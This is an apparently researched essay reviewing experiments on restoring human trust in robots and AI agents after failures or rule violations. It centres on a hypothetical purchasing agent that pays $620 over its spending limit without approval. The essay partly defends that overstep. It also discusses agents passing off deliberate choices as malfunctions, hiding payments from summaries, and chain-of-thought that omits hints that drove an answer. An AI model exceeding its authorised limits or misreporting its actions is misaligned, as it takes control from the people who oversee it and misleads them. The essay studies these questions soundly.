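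Kox and colleagues suggest two other reasons why the outcome mattered so much. First, the failure was total. They contrast it with an earlier experiment in which a robot helping people make an omelette sometimes dropped an egg, which did not threaten the meal. People preferred an expressive robot that made mistakes to a more efficient one that was not expressive. Second, participants could only listen. Being able to question a robot might shift people's attention from the result to the decision, and language models now make this practical. The manager could ask her agent which readings it had checked, for example, but nobody in these experiments could ask anything. The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) had already suggested in its title that results can outweigh insight into how a robot thinks.

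Good luck also distorts trust. Trust in the silent robot recovered significantly after its shortcut worked, even though the robot had departed without warning from a plan its partner had orders to follow strictly. Likewise, a manager who learns only that the vaccines are safe may forgive an agent that never checked a second thermometer, and may leave that agent in charge of the next emergency.

An agent that says beforehand how sure it is might protect itself against a bad result and its user against undeserved confidence. Du and colleagues cite two driving studies in which showing drivers the car's uncertainty increased their trust and improved their understanding of its limits. The robot at the river could have said that the bed looked dry but it hadn't tested the ground. The purchasing agent could have written, "I can't confirm that the sensor is right, but if it is, the vaccines will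 spoil before you wake." The manager would then have known, before she learned the outcome, that the $620 might be wasted.

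## Which reasons restore trust, and which make matters worse?

Explaining a departure from the plan helped the robots in the river, search and fire cases. But people also learn from the explanation what a machine will put ahead of their instructions, and they may not like it. Attribution theory implies that a deliberate overspend can reduce trust more than a software fault would.

### The explosion

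Kox and colleagues directly compared a fault with a choice in their military game. Participants played scouts who had to search an area for enemy troops as thoroughly and quickly as they could, knowing that it contained explosives. A partner with an explosives sensor led the way and spoke to them through a headset, but they could not reply. The partner was a human soldier for half the participants and a four-legged robot for the rest. The partner first steered them safely around one explosive. After its next instruction, another went off a few metres ahead, which startled them but did no harm.

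The partner then explained what had happened. In one mission it blamed a weak sensor, saying "I failed to advise you correctly" and "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other it described a choice, saying "I advised you to take the quickest route because we had to keep moving" and adding that they had been losing time. Both times it acknowledged that it had exposed the participant to danger. All 44 participants heard both explanations and rated the partner from 1 to 5.

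| Explanation | Ground of trust | Before the explosion | Just after | After the explanation | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sensor | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 / 1.6 = 38% |
| Weak sensor | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 0.7 / 0.7 = 100% |
| Weak sensor | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0.8 / 0.9 = 89% |
| Fast route | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.4 / 1.8 = 22% |
| Fast route | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 | −0.5 / 0.8 = −63% |
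| Fast route | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 0.1 / 1.0 = 10% |

Before the partner spoke, participants rated its benevolence almost the same in both missions. Afterwards the ratings were 1.1 points apart, a large gap on a scale of 1 to 5.

The fast-route explanation did no better on ability, although Kox and colleagues had expected it to, since choosing a risk takes more skill than missing one. Some participants seem to have blamed the sensor instead of the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. One wrote that the robot "bases its decisions on what its sensors detect". If people can separate a robot from its own sensor, the manager can presumably separate a purchasing program from a fridge thermometer.

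Final benevolence ratings were the same for the human and the robot, at 2.7 after the fast-route explanation and 3.8 after the sensor explanation. This is weak evidence against the idea that people forgive machines more readily than humans for calculated risks. Each group had only 22 people, and both partners were characters in a video game. Participants rated the human partner at just 2.7 out of 5 for human-likeness, against 2.2 for the robot.

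Participants also liked the partner less after hearing that it had chosen the fast route. Their willingness to take it on another mission averaged 2.5, compared with 3.0 for the partner with the weak sensor, but this difference could be due to chance. Participants who would take one of the partners again were no more likely than the rest to take the other one, so people may have disagreed about which failing was worse.

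### Why the fast-route explanation did so badly

People may forgive errors and resent choices, but the two explanations also differed in other ways, some of which may matter more.

The partner with the weak sensor admitted that it had failed, which Kox and colleagues suggest may have turned its explanation into an apology. The partner that chose the fast route admitted the danger but never said it had been wrong. To separate the effect of the choice from that of the missing admission, the experiment would have needed a partner that said "I chose the fast route, and I shouldn't have", and perhaps another that reported a weak sensor without admitting failure. The experiment also had no partner that stayed silent, and participants gave their last ratings after walking on for a while without another explosion, so some of the recovery after the sensor explanation may have come from the uneventful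 walk. The walk can't account for the difference in trust between the two explanations, because it was the same in both missions.

It is also doubtful whether participants thought the choice was justified. The partner didn't say what would happen if the team arrived late, and a scout might well think that saving a few minutes was not worth an explosion. The researchers asked participants an open question about the morality of the partner's decisions but reported no score for agreement with this one. Kox and colleagues point out that soldiers might have taken the explanation better than students did, because their training may teach them to put the mission before their own safety.

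The partner broke an understanding rather than an explicit rule, since participants believed it was there to keep them away from explosives. The experiment is therefore good evidence that admitting a deliberate choice can reduce trust, but much weaker evidence about what happens to trust when the choice was right.

Timing may have added to the damage. Participants learned only halfway through the mission that their safety was not the partner's first concern. Kox and colleagues think the late disclosure may have looked dishonest, which would help explain why ratings of integrity stayed low. They expect that people would react less strongly if they knew the partner's priorities from the start. In support, they cite their earlier study, in which an agent that stated how certain it was of its advice, such as 80%, lost less trust when the advice was wrong. That study tested disclosing certainty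 rather than priorities, though, and nobody has yet tested a partner that announces beforehand what it will risk.

The explanation that restored more trust did not necessarily give people a more accurate view of their partner. Participants rated their partner's ability higher after hearing about the weak sensor, even though it was still too weak to detect the next explosive. Those who heard about the fast route correctly learned that their partner would accept danger to them to save time. Kox and colleagues accept that losing trust can be a sensible response to such information. Still, the result creates a bad incentive, because on these numbers an agent trained to earn high ratings would do better to describe its choices as malfunctions.

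### Whose interest the violation served

Kox and colleagues attribute the fall in benevolence scores to the partner putting the mission ahead of the participant. The partner wasn't being selfish, since it gained nothing from arriving early, but a partner can serve the team and still score badly on benevolence towards the person following it.

In other settings, people do approve of machines that put the group first. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) found that participants judged both robots and humans advising someone in a moral dilemma more positively when the advice favoured the common good over one individual's life. The scouts probably reacted differently because they were the ones walking towards the explosive, whereas the participants were judging advice about other people. If so, studies that use written dilemmas will tend to overestimate how well users take the news that a machine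 put the group's interests ahead of theirs.

The purchasing agent is in a better position than the scout's partner because it can truthfully say that it acted for the clinic that paid. If it had instead taken the money from the manager's training budget, the same explanation might have satisfied the nurse, who needed the vaccines, while the manager learned from it that her plans came second.

### Causes and justifications

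The most direct comparison of causal explanations and justifications is a 2023 experiment by Bertram Malle and Elizabeth Phillips. As Hanson and colleagues summarise it, participants read about robots in moral dilemmas where both acting and not acting could break a norm. People kept their trust in robots that justified a decision by citing a norm, and blamed them less, but a causal explanation did not have this effect even though it was correct.

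For the purchasing agent, that would favour "The limit is there to protect the clinic, and losing the vaccines would have cost it more" over "The fridge passed 8°C and the emergency routine placed the order." But the second message may work better at the clinic than a similar message did in a dilemma, because a clinic manager knows that warm vaccines spoil and can supply the missing norm herself. The robot at the river also gave little more than a fact, and trust in it held steady, presumably because its partner already wanted to reach the supplies quickly. A fact is probably enough when the human shares the machine's goal and only lacks information, but when two of her goals conflict, she also needs to know why the machine prioritised one over the other.

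The scout's partner cited the mission's need for speed, which shows that appealing to a goal is not enough to restore trust. The likely reason is that people trust a robot more when they agree with its decision, the other result that Briggs and Wasylyshyn draw from Malle and Phillips's research. A justification reveals which value a robot acted on, so it should reassure people who hold that value and may alarm those who don't.

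*Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* offers the strongest evidence that justifications do little to restore trust. In the study, a robot did morally ambiguous things and explained them in one of five ways: as serving itself, serving others, or being good, logical or normal. When people watched the robot on video, the kind of explanation had no significant effect on how they judged it or trusted it. When the robot was in the room, people held it less responsible for behaviour that affected someone's freedom if it called the behaviour normal, but they didn't trust it more.

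A null result on average could hide opposite effects, with each explanation pleasing some people and annoying others. The researchers checked for something like this by recording how participants would have explained the behaviour themselves. In the video study, it made no apparent difference whether the robot's explanation matched the participant's. When the robot was present, people preferred to keep further away from it if its explanation differed from their own, which hints at a reaction that the trust ratings missed. The comparison only partly tests whether agreement matters, because people can explain an act the same way as the robot without approving of it.

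The two sets of results may also differ because of how specific the reasons were. "It was the logical thing to do" could be said of almost any act and gives the manager nothing to agree with or check, whereas "Replacing the vaccines would have cost $8,000" applies to one payment on one night. This is a guess, because no experiment has compared vague and specific justifications for the same violation.

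A justification also has to make sense to the person who hears it. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) tested a system that produces explanations for a robot that must follow several norms at once. For example, the robot might have to explain why it did not leave a shop holding everything. People understood the system's explanations better than those from either of two comparison versions. The type of explanation also affected how much they trusted the robot to obey norms in a principled way, although the system's lead over one of the versions fell just short of statistical significance.

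Some violations may be impossible to justify. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* asked people to justify robots that had deceived someone. It defines a justification as an appeal to a norm that overrides the one the robot broke. People could often justify a robot that lied about the outside world, perhaps because they knew of kind reasons for such lies. They offered the fewest justifications for a robot that concealed something about itself, and they more often held another party responsible as well. If an agent breaks a spending rule by paying $620 for a repair, and leaves the payment out of its morning summary instead of reporting it at once, it has also hidden what it can do. A good reason for the repair would not justify hiding that.

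### Taking the blame and blaming circumstances

In the sensor explanation, the partner both took the blame ("I failed") and passed it to a component. Experiments on ordinary failures suggest that taking the blame works better. Maartje de Graaf of Utrecht University had 60 people play a collaborative game with a humanoid robot that blamed either itself or its human partner when things went wrong, correctly in some versions and wrongly in others. People rated the robot more positively when it blamed itself, and apparently most positively when the failure had not been its fault.

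*Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* describes two further experiments with similar results. In one, a robot that had made a logical error did best when it blamed itself, saying, for example, "Sorry, I was too timid to ask questions", and less well when it blamed the wording of the question. However, *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* notes that taking responsibility sometimes fails to help, and suggests that people respond best to the kind of blame they expect.

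None of these machines had a good reason for what went wrong, which limits what we can learn from them about the $620 payment. If the agent says "I should not have paid", the manager may feel better for a while. But if it would pay again, she will be worse informed than before, and she will feel doubly misled when it does. Participants in de Graaf's experiment rated false self-blame well, which suggests that she might not notice the problem until then.

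Blaming circumstances can be right after a justified violation, even though it looks weak after a failure. A robot that loses a game and blames its partner seems to be dodging responsibility. But when the agent reports that the fridge was warming and that nobody answered its two requests for approval, it is giving the facts that made the payment reasonable. A similar explanation worked for the searching robot, which pointed to something in its surroundings. The agent can explain the circumstances and still take responsibility by saying, "Nobody answered, so I decided to pay."

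### When a machine says it can't

Machines that refuse an order can often give another convenient reason, that they are unable to carry it out. Hanson and colleagues tested whether people want to hear this reason. They showed 97 Americans videos of a small humanoid robot standing between two people, one of them asleep. The other person told the robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto the sleeper, and the cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Participants already knew that the robot would find pushing somewhat challenging and throwing nearly impossible. Each participant saw three of the nine orders and chose the best of four refusals after each one.

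| What the robot said besides refusing | Times chosen, out of 291 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The act would be wrong | 132 | 45% |
| The act would be wrong, and it would probably fail | 126 | 43% |
| It would probably fail | 13 | 4% |
| Nothing | 20 | 7% |

Almost nine in ten choices included the moral reason. The proportions hardly changed with how harmful the order was or how likely the robot was to fail. People who wanted only the moral reason tended to find the practical one irrelevant. One wrote that the robot's throwing ability "should not be the decisive factor". Those who wanted both liked the extra detail, or thought that knowing the robot couldn't carry out the order would stop the person from asking again.

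Saying only "I can't" also misleads, because it suggests that the robot sees nothing wrong with the order and would have thrown the coffee if its arm had been better. Giving only the moral reason may suggest that the robot could have carried out the order, when it would certainly have failed.

Participants chose the reply they preferred rather than rating trust, and they agreed that the orders were wrong. They rated even pushing an empty cup onto the sleeper well above the bottom of the wrongness scale. The manager who wants the fridge's power cut, by contrast, means no harm. But if the agent tells her only that it has no remote switch, she may pull the plug herself. Also telling her that the fridge is full of vaccines would be just as truthful and far more likely to save them.

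### Reasons that sound wrong from a machine

A reason that works when a person gives it can fail when a machine gives it. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) asked people to imagine that a stranger, either a human or a small robot, offered them a cookie during a walk. The stranger said the cookies were left over from a meal with friends and, in half the versions, also offered $2 to anyone who would eat one. Earlier research had found that such excessive generosity leads people to imagine "phantom costs", hidden risks or bad intentions that would explain the offer.

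The 292 people in the analysis rated how plausible it was that the stranger had just eaten cookies with friends. The average rating was 5.45 out of 7 when the stranger was human and 2.75 when it was a robot. People who found the story less plausible suspected worse intentions, trusted the stranger less and were less likely to accept the cookie. Moral trust and trust in performance were both lower by about the same amount, so the doubts extended beyond motives.

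Lebrun and colleagues measured plausibility but did not vary it. Participants rated the story after deciding whether to eat the cookie, so refusing it could have made them more inclined to find the story absurd. A stronger test would have the same robot give a believable reason in one version, such as clearing leftovers from a café, and the story about a meal with friends in another.

The purchasing agent has no reason to mention friends, but designers could easily give it lines that are almost as odd. If it said "I was worried sick about the patients," the manager might wonder who wrote the line and why. Unexplained generosity can also raise suspicion. If a vendor refunded its commission on purchases over the limit without saying why, the manager might suspect a hidden motive.

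Moral language is riskier for a machine than factual language, even when people agree with its conclusion. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decisions, participants received ethical advice from either a robot or a human adviser. Those advised by the robot often questioned whether it understood morality. "I do not trust the morals of a computer", one wrote. Some thought its suggestion was probably well informed but still did not trust its moral reasoning. When they followed the advice, they gave their own reasons, such as fewer deaths.

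This seems to conflict with Malle and Phillips's finding that a robot should cite norms. The conflict shrinks if it matters whose norm the robot cites. The warehouse robot cited safety regulations rather than a conscience of its own. The purchasing agent could likewise cite the clinic's policy on storing vaccines, if there is one, and the manager could look it up.

### What the agent could tell the manager

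A reason for breaking a rule is most likely to restore trust when the violation served the person hearing the reason, when that person shares the value behind it, and when the reason is believable coming from a machine. These conditions come from separate experiments, mostly about failures, refusals or imagined dilemmas, and no one has tested them together on a justified violation. Still, if they hold, some reasonable-sounding explanations should work better than others.

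The manager may well agree with the justification "Patients' health matters more than money" as a general statement. But she doesn't expect the program to have moral views, and the statement doesn't show where the agent would stop spending. She would probably react best at first to "The system had a fault and overspent", but that is false. The agent could instead say, "The fridge passed 8°C at 1:50 and you didn't answer two requests for approval. I paid $620 because the clinic would have lost $8,000 of vaccines." She would then know what happened, whose interest the payment served, and that the agent went over the limit deliberately.

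That last piece of information will not reassure everyone. The clinic's accountant objects to any payment past the limit and will read it as an admission.

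## Do apologies, promises and compensation help, and for how long?

An agent that has admitted to deliberately exceeding its limit can still apologize, promise to act differently or offer compensation. Researchers have tested all three with people, robots and chatbots, but nearly always after an error or a selfish act. Some responses that work in those cases would be dishonest coming from an agent that would do the same thing again.

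### The accused accountant

Much of this research builds on an experiment by Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*. They asked 200 students to act as a manager hiring a tax accountant. The students watched a video of a job interview in which the recruiter mentioned that the applicant's last employer had accused her of understating a client's capital gains on a tax return. Half the videos attributed the alleged error to her not knowing the tax code, a failure of competence, and the rest said she had allegedly done it on purpose, a failure of integrity. She then either apologised, taking responsibility and saying it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

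The table shows how likely the students were to hire her, on a scale of 1 to 7. The "before" and "after accusation" scores come from a separate group of 71 students, so the recovery fractions are approximate.

| Accusation | Before | After accusation | After apology | After denial | Recovery, apology | Recovery, denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the tax code | 5.28 | 3.26 | 4.56 | 4.22 | 64% | 48% |
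| Misfiled on purpose | 4.84 | 2.00 | 3.57 | 4.45 | 55% | 86% |

Apologising worked a little better than denial after the failure of competence, but denial worked much better after the failure of integrity. Kim and colleagues explain this with Reeder and Brewer's theory that one dishonest act reveals more about a person than one incompetent act does. An apology confirms guilt but also signals that the person means to do better. That signal outweighs the guilt when the fault is incompetence, but not when it is dishonesty.

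The purchasing agent paid deliberately, so these results might seem to favour denial. But the students didn't know whether the accusation was true, while the clinic's manager has a payment log. Kim and colleagues' second study, with 444 students, is closer to her position. After the interview, the students read a ruling from the state accountancy board that found the applicant either guilty or innocent. These are the ratings, from 1 to 7, when the accusation was that she had misfiled on purpose:

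| Board's ruling | Her response | Integrity | Likelihood of hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | Apology | 2.63 | 4.07 |
| Guilty | Denial | 2.72 | 2.82 |
| Innocent | Apology | 3.39 | 4.38 |
| Innocent | Denial | 5.30 | 5.67 |

After the board found her guilty, her earlier denial no longer protected her reputation for integrity and made the students much less willing to hire her. The same would probably happen to an agent that denied making a payment recorded in its own log.

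The "innocent" rows suggest that apologising can backfire. Students were less willing to hire the applicant who apologised and was later cleared than the one who denied the accusation and was cleared, perhaps because the apology now looked false. An agent that apologised for the payment would be in a similar position if the manager then read the temperature log and concluded that the payment was right. The comparison is loose, because the board found that the applicant had not done what she was accused of, whereas the manager would find that the agent had a good reason for what it did.

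Neither study included a deliberate act done for the other person's benefit. In *Denial outperforms apology*, Fuoli et al. describe integrity violations as cases where someone is accused of deliberately abusing trust for personal gain. The agent gained nothing from the repair, so the manager might not take its admission as proof of bad character.

### The robot that broke its promise

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don’t Believe You*, made the same comparison with a robot. They had 82 people play ten one-minute rounds of an asteroid-shooting game against a small humanoid. Before the third round, the robot promised not to use a power-up that freezes the other player's spaceship for 15 seconds. The robot then used the power-up, saying either "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" or "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, it either apologised or denied having pushed the button.

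In the next round, the players got a power-up that let them freeze the robot in return. Only 14% did so if the robot had claimed it had made a mistake and apologised, compared with 29% if it had claimed a mistake and then denied everything. If the robot had gloated, 30% froze it after an apology and 60% after it denied everything.

Denial provoked the most retaliation after the deliberate act, although that was where it had worked best for the accountant. This is probably because the players had just seen the robot freeze them and heard it cheer, so they knew it was guilty. At the end of the game, trust ratings were higher for apology than for denial when the robot had claimed a mistake (3.54 against 2.73 out of 7), but about the same when it had gloated.

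Admitting the broken promise also had a drawback. Players who heard the gloating robot say "I promised I wouldn't, and I did" agreed more strongly that it had lied to them (6.50 out of 7) than players who heard it deny everything (5.05).

The anger didn't last. Players who had heard the gloating were more likely to retaliate at their first opportunity, but not at their second, two rounds later. Similarly, a manager who cuts the agent's limit on the morning of the bank alert might restore it by the end of the week, whatever the agent says. But the robot was an opponent in a game, it had no good reason for what it did, and nobody lost anything that mattered.

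### Offering to make up the loss

An apology doesn't restore what the injured person lost. *Trust in human-robot collaboration* (Nagy, 2023) compared apologies with compensation and three other responses in an online game where people and a robot searched a maze for gold coins. The robot shared its coins for three rounds. In the next four, it either found nothing or kept its coins, and after each of these rounds it gave one type of response. The 217 people in the analysis then rated how much they trusted the robot's performance and morals, from 1 to 7.

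| Robot's response | Found nothing: performance | Found nothing: moral | Kept the coins: performance | Kept the coins: moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 3.29 | 3.76 | 3.39 | 1.90 |
| Compensation | 4.04 | 4.68 | 4.27 | 2.46 |
| Denial | 3.65 | 3.75 | 3.89 | 2.45 |
| Explanation | 3.05 | 3.83 | 3.47 | 2.80 |
| Silence | 3.75 | 3.86 | 4.16 | 3.09 |

The journal version of the study, *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), calls compensation the most effective strategy and reports that it also made people more willing to work with the robot again and less uncomfortable with it. The thesis figures support a narrower claim, that compensation clearly beat apology and explanation on performance trust but did not clearly beat silence. After the selfish act, the silent robot had the highest average moral trust, although no difference between single strategies on that measure was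 statistically clear.

The game's design put apologies and explanations at a disadvantage. The robot repeated its offence round after round, so each "I am truly sorry" came just before another offence. The selfish robot's explanations included "I wanted to keep them for myself", which is honest but gives people no reason to trust it. The low score for explanations therefore isn't evidence against explaining a good decision.

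Compensation was also partly a promise. Nagy had fixed the robot's scores in advance, so a robot that had found nothing could promise extra coins for the next round and then find none. People still rated it well, perhaps because it had addressed their loss instead of expressing regret.

A laboratory study, *Would You Trust Me Now?*, found that a robot's denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did, whether the robot had failed at the task or acted without integrity. People who were generally inclined to trust were more receptive to apologies.

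### Why the results disagree

Other experiments on robots have had conflicting results even on whether apologies work. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having the Right Attitude*, counted seven that tested them. Three found that apologies repaired trust, three found no effect, and one found they made matters worse. Of five studies on explanations, one found they worked, three found they didn't, and one had mixed results. Only two had tested promises directly. In one, a promise worked only when the robot also gave an explanation. In the other, it restored people's belief in the robot's benevolence but not in its ability or integrity.

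Part of the disagreement probably arises because the label "explanation" covers different kinds of message. In Esterwood and Robert's own experiment, a warehouse robot that fetched the wrong box "explained" itself by saying "I see, that was the wrong serial number." This admits an error without saying what caused it. The robot that reported a dried-up river gave its partner a reason to approve of the detour. Averaging the results for both kinds of message reveals little about the effect of either.

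In an experiment with 100 participants, Esterwood and Robert found that how well an attempt to repair trust worked also depended on how much the person liked the idea of working with robots. This attitude mattered most for promises.

The same two researchers have since combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared attempts to repair trust with no attempt. According to Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, apologies and explanations did best, but the overall benefit was, in Esterwood's words, "so small that it's not practically meaningful". This fits Nagy's results, in which silence did about as well as anything the robot said.

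Two recent experiments on conversational AI are more encouraging. In *Can “AI” Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025), 357 people used an online shop's customer-service chatbot that misunderstood them or failed to understand them at all. People trusted it more if it apologised or explained the error than if it attempted no repair. Asking the customer questions did not help, and repairs the chatbot made itself worked better than those that needed the customer's help. The apology, which treats the chatbot somewhat like a person, did no better or worse than the more technical responses.

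In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) had people build LEGO cars with guidance from an assistant based on a large language model. People trusted the assistant more if it admitted its mistakes than if it didn't try to repair trust, and admitting them early tended to work better.

Both systems had made mistakes, and their users presumably wanted mainly the correct answer. The purchasing agent has no correct answer to supply, because the disagreement is about whether it should have paid. Still, the result on early admission is a reason for it to report the payment at once instead of waiting for the morning summary.

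### When the agent would do it again

The usual responses to a violation are poorly suited to a justified one. Apologizing for the payment concedes that paying was wrong, and denying the payment is false. Promising never to go over the limit again may mean promising to let the vaccines spoil next time. Offering to refund the whole $620 could suggest that the money was wasted.

The agent could instead apologise for the cost, defend the decision, offer to repair the damage, and promise to change how it gives notice. For example:

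"I'm sorry that this took $620 out of your budget and that you heard about it from the bank. The vaccines would have spoiled before you woke, so I would pay again in the same situation. I have drafted changes to this month's orders that would save $400, for you to approve or reject. From now on, I will ring both you and the nurse on duty before I pay anything over the limit."

No experiment appears to have tested apologies, promises and compensation together, whether or not the violation was justified. The case for combining them has to rest on studies of each one separately.

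Denial protected the innocent accountant because it stopped people from concluding that she was dishonest. An agent that broke a rule for a good reason could honestly get the same protection by admitting the act but denying that it was wrong. If the manager doesn't accept the reason, the defence will fail and the agent will have admitted to a deliberate breach. Kox and colleagues found that trust was harder to repair after a deliberate breach than after an error.

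The medicine-delivery study, *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, gives some support to the repair and the promise. Its long explanations also named a remedy, such as a staff member having cleaned a smudged camera lens. These messages had an estimated 10% chance of turning low trust into high, compared with 4% for an apology with a general promise and 0% for a denial. Denial was best at keeping trust that was already high, with an estimated 88% chance compared with 67% for the apology and promise. The estimates come from only 16 people, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

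The agent should ask before it repairs anything, although some research on errors suggests otherwise. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites an experiment by Lane and colleagues in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking regained more trust than robots that waited for approval. But the manager's complaint is that the agent acted without approval, and it would be doing so again if it cancelled $400 of orders by itself to balance the budget.

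The agent has to make a promise it can keep. It can ring two phones, but it can't make anyone answer, so "I will never pay without your approval" would fail the next time the user slept through a call. If the agent instead promises to ring both phones and offers to make a test call, she can check that promise long before the next emergency.

Expressing regret is the riskiest part of the message. "I'm sorry, but I would do it again" can sound like no apology, and the manager may hear only the second half. Researchers could test this by giving some people the full message and others a version with one part missing. They would also need a group that hears only the defence, since the other three parts might add nothing to a good reason.

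### The third time

Any response may become less effective with repeated use. In another experiment by Esterwood and Robert, with 240 participants, a robot violated people's trust three times and responded each time with an apology, denial, explanation or promise. A World Economic Forum article (2023) reports that none of these responses fully restored people's view of the robot's trustworthiness after the third violation.

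That may be good judgement rather than stubbornness. In the pair's experiment with 100 people, the robot brought the wrong box three times out of ten, and nobody should fully trust a robot with that record, however well it apologises. Esterwood advises making sure a robot has mastered a task before it tries to win back trust, because another failure could lose that trust permanently.

Promises carry the most risk because they give people a new expectation, which another failure also breaks. In the online study *Robot Broken Promise?*, a robot repeatedly failed by saying one thing while its body language conveyed another. Trust fell significantly more when the robot promised to do better and then broke the promise than when it gave a general apology.

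Trust does not always keep falling when a robot fails repeatedly. Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people solve six puzzles with a one-armed robot that failed in the second, fourth and sixth. Each time, it froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure, with no clear further decline after that.

The robot repeated the same failure for some participants and failed in a different way each time for others, but this made no significant difference to trust. After the second failure, participants who saw varied failures thought the robot less intelligent, but that difference had disappeared by the third. Only 18 people saw the same failure repeated, so the study could have missed a modest benefit of consistency.

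Showing awareness of the failure mattered more. When the robot misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, it kept more trust if it mentioned the failure than if it carried on without comment. A vague "Something might have gone wrong with me" worked about as well as naming the fault and correcting it. When the robot froze and then recovered, acknowledging the freeze made no difference, perhaps because there was nothing left to fix.

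The purchasing agent could show the same awareness by telling the manager that it went over her limit before she finds out herself. If it reports the $620 as an ordinary purchase, she may suspect that it has lost track of the rule. But the robot in the puzzle study admitted that it had failed, whereas the agent would be admitting that it knowingly went over the limit.

Repeated justified violations may differ from repeated errors because they can be evidence of competence. An agent that overspends on three emergency repairs and saves the vaccines each time has shown that it handles emergencies well, whereas a robot that fetches the wrong box three times has shown that it is bad at fetching boxes. The manager could also learn when to expect an overspend, which would restore some of the predictability she lost the first time.

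If she can't confirm the emergencies, however, each new one should make her more suspicious. Suppose that a sound agent goes over its limit only in real emergencies, about once a year on average, while a careless one does so six times a year. Suppose also that she starts out 90% sure that hers is sound, and that overspends occur independently of each other. The chance that it is sound then depends on how many overspends she sees in three months:

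| Overspends in three months | Chance that the agent is sound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 47% |
| 3 | 13% |

Given these numbers, she would be right to lose trust after the third overspend, even if every explanation sounded reasonable. But if she knew that all three emergencies were real, she could no longer infer anything about the agent's carelessness from the number of overspends.

No experiment appears to have tested repeated justified violations, so we don't know whether people make this distinction or simply count broken rules. A test would also have to let participants change the rule. After the second genuine emergency, a sensible manager might allow the agent to spend up to $1,000 on a failing fridge when nobody answers the phone. The third repair would then be within its instructions and need no apology.

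## Can a user tell a good reason from a good story?

Players in Webb and colleagues' firefighting game regained almost all their trust in a robot that said it was helping someone evacuate, even though they never saw that person. A robot stuck behind a door could have sent the same message. The clinic's manager has a similar problem on the morning after the $620 repair, because an agent built on a language model can write a plausible reason whether or not it had one. An explanation should restore her trust only to the extent that a worse agent would have struggled to give it.

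### What a story is worth

Suppose the manager is 80% sure that her new agent is careful, meaning that it breaks rules only when that is warranted, in 2 tasks out of 100. She sees a 20% chance that it is loose, and breaks them in those 2 tasks and in 18 more. Bayes' rule gives the belief she should hold after new evidence. She multiplies her starting belief in each kind of agent by how often that kind would produce the evidence, then works out the careful agent's share of the total. If she knows only that the agent broke a rule, the result is

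chance that it is careful = (0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.016 / 0.056 = 29%

Now suppose the agent gives her a convincing explanation. A careful agent can always do this, because it always has a good reason. If a loose agent can convincingly explain 80% of its violations, its term in the formula shrinks only from 0.040 to 0.032, and her belief that the agent is careful rises to 0.016 / 0.048, or 33%.

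She might instead confirm that the occasion was warranted, perhaps by reading a thermometer that the agent doesn't control. A loose agent breaks a rule on a warranted occasion in only 2 tasks out of 100, so its term falls to 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004. Her belief returns to 0.016 / 0.020, or 80%.

On these numbers, the explanation justifies recovering about 9% of the lost belief, and the confirmation justifies recovering all of it. The players in the firefighting game regained far more than 9%, though perhaps not only because of the message.

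How much an explanation is worth depends on how easily a loose agent can invent one.

| Share of its violations that a loose agent can explain convincingly | Chance that the agent is careful, after a convincing explanation |
|---|---|
| 100% | 29% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 10% | 80% |

In the last row, the loose agent can explain only the violations that were warranted, so hearing a good explanation is as informative as checking. A program that can report only sensor codes might come close to that. A language model probably belongs near the top of the table.

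Even three confirmed emergencies in a row can't raise the manager's belief that the agent is careful above 80%, because a careful agent and a loose one would both have broken the rule each time. Her belief can go higher only if she had another worry that the violation removes, such as that the agent was rigid and would let the vaccines spoil before it made an exception. If she had started at 80% careful, 10% loose and 10% rigid, a warranted violation would rule out the rigid agent and raise her belief to 0.80 / 0.90, or 89%. This may partly explain why the refusing robot did so well in Briggs and Wasylyshyn's warehouse study, where the other robot was rigid.

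### Does displayed reasoning show what drove the act?

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the manager could read what the agent wrote before it paid, that might seem more reliable than a story composed afterwards. Researchers usually test such reasoning by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it.

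In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether 12 open-weight models acknowledged hints that changed their answers to 498 multiple-choice questions. The models did so between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. In a 2025 test by Yanda Chen and colleagues that Young cites, the rates were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates depend partly on how researchers classify the responses. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

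Young also found that the models were much more open in their reasoning than in their answers. Using a keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages and 28.6% of the answers. A manager who reads only the agent's final message is therefore less likely to see one.

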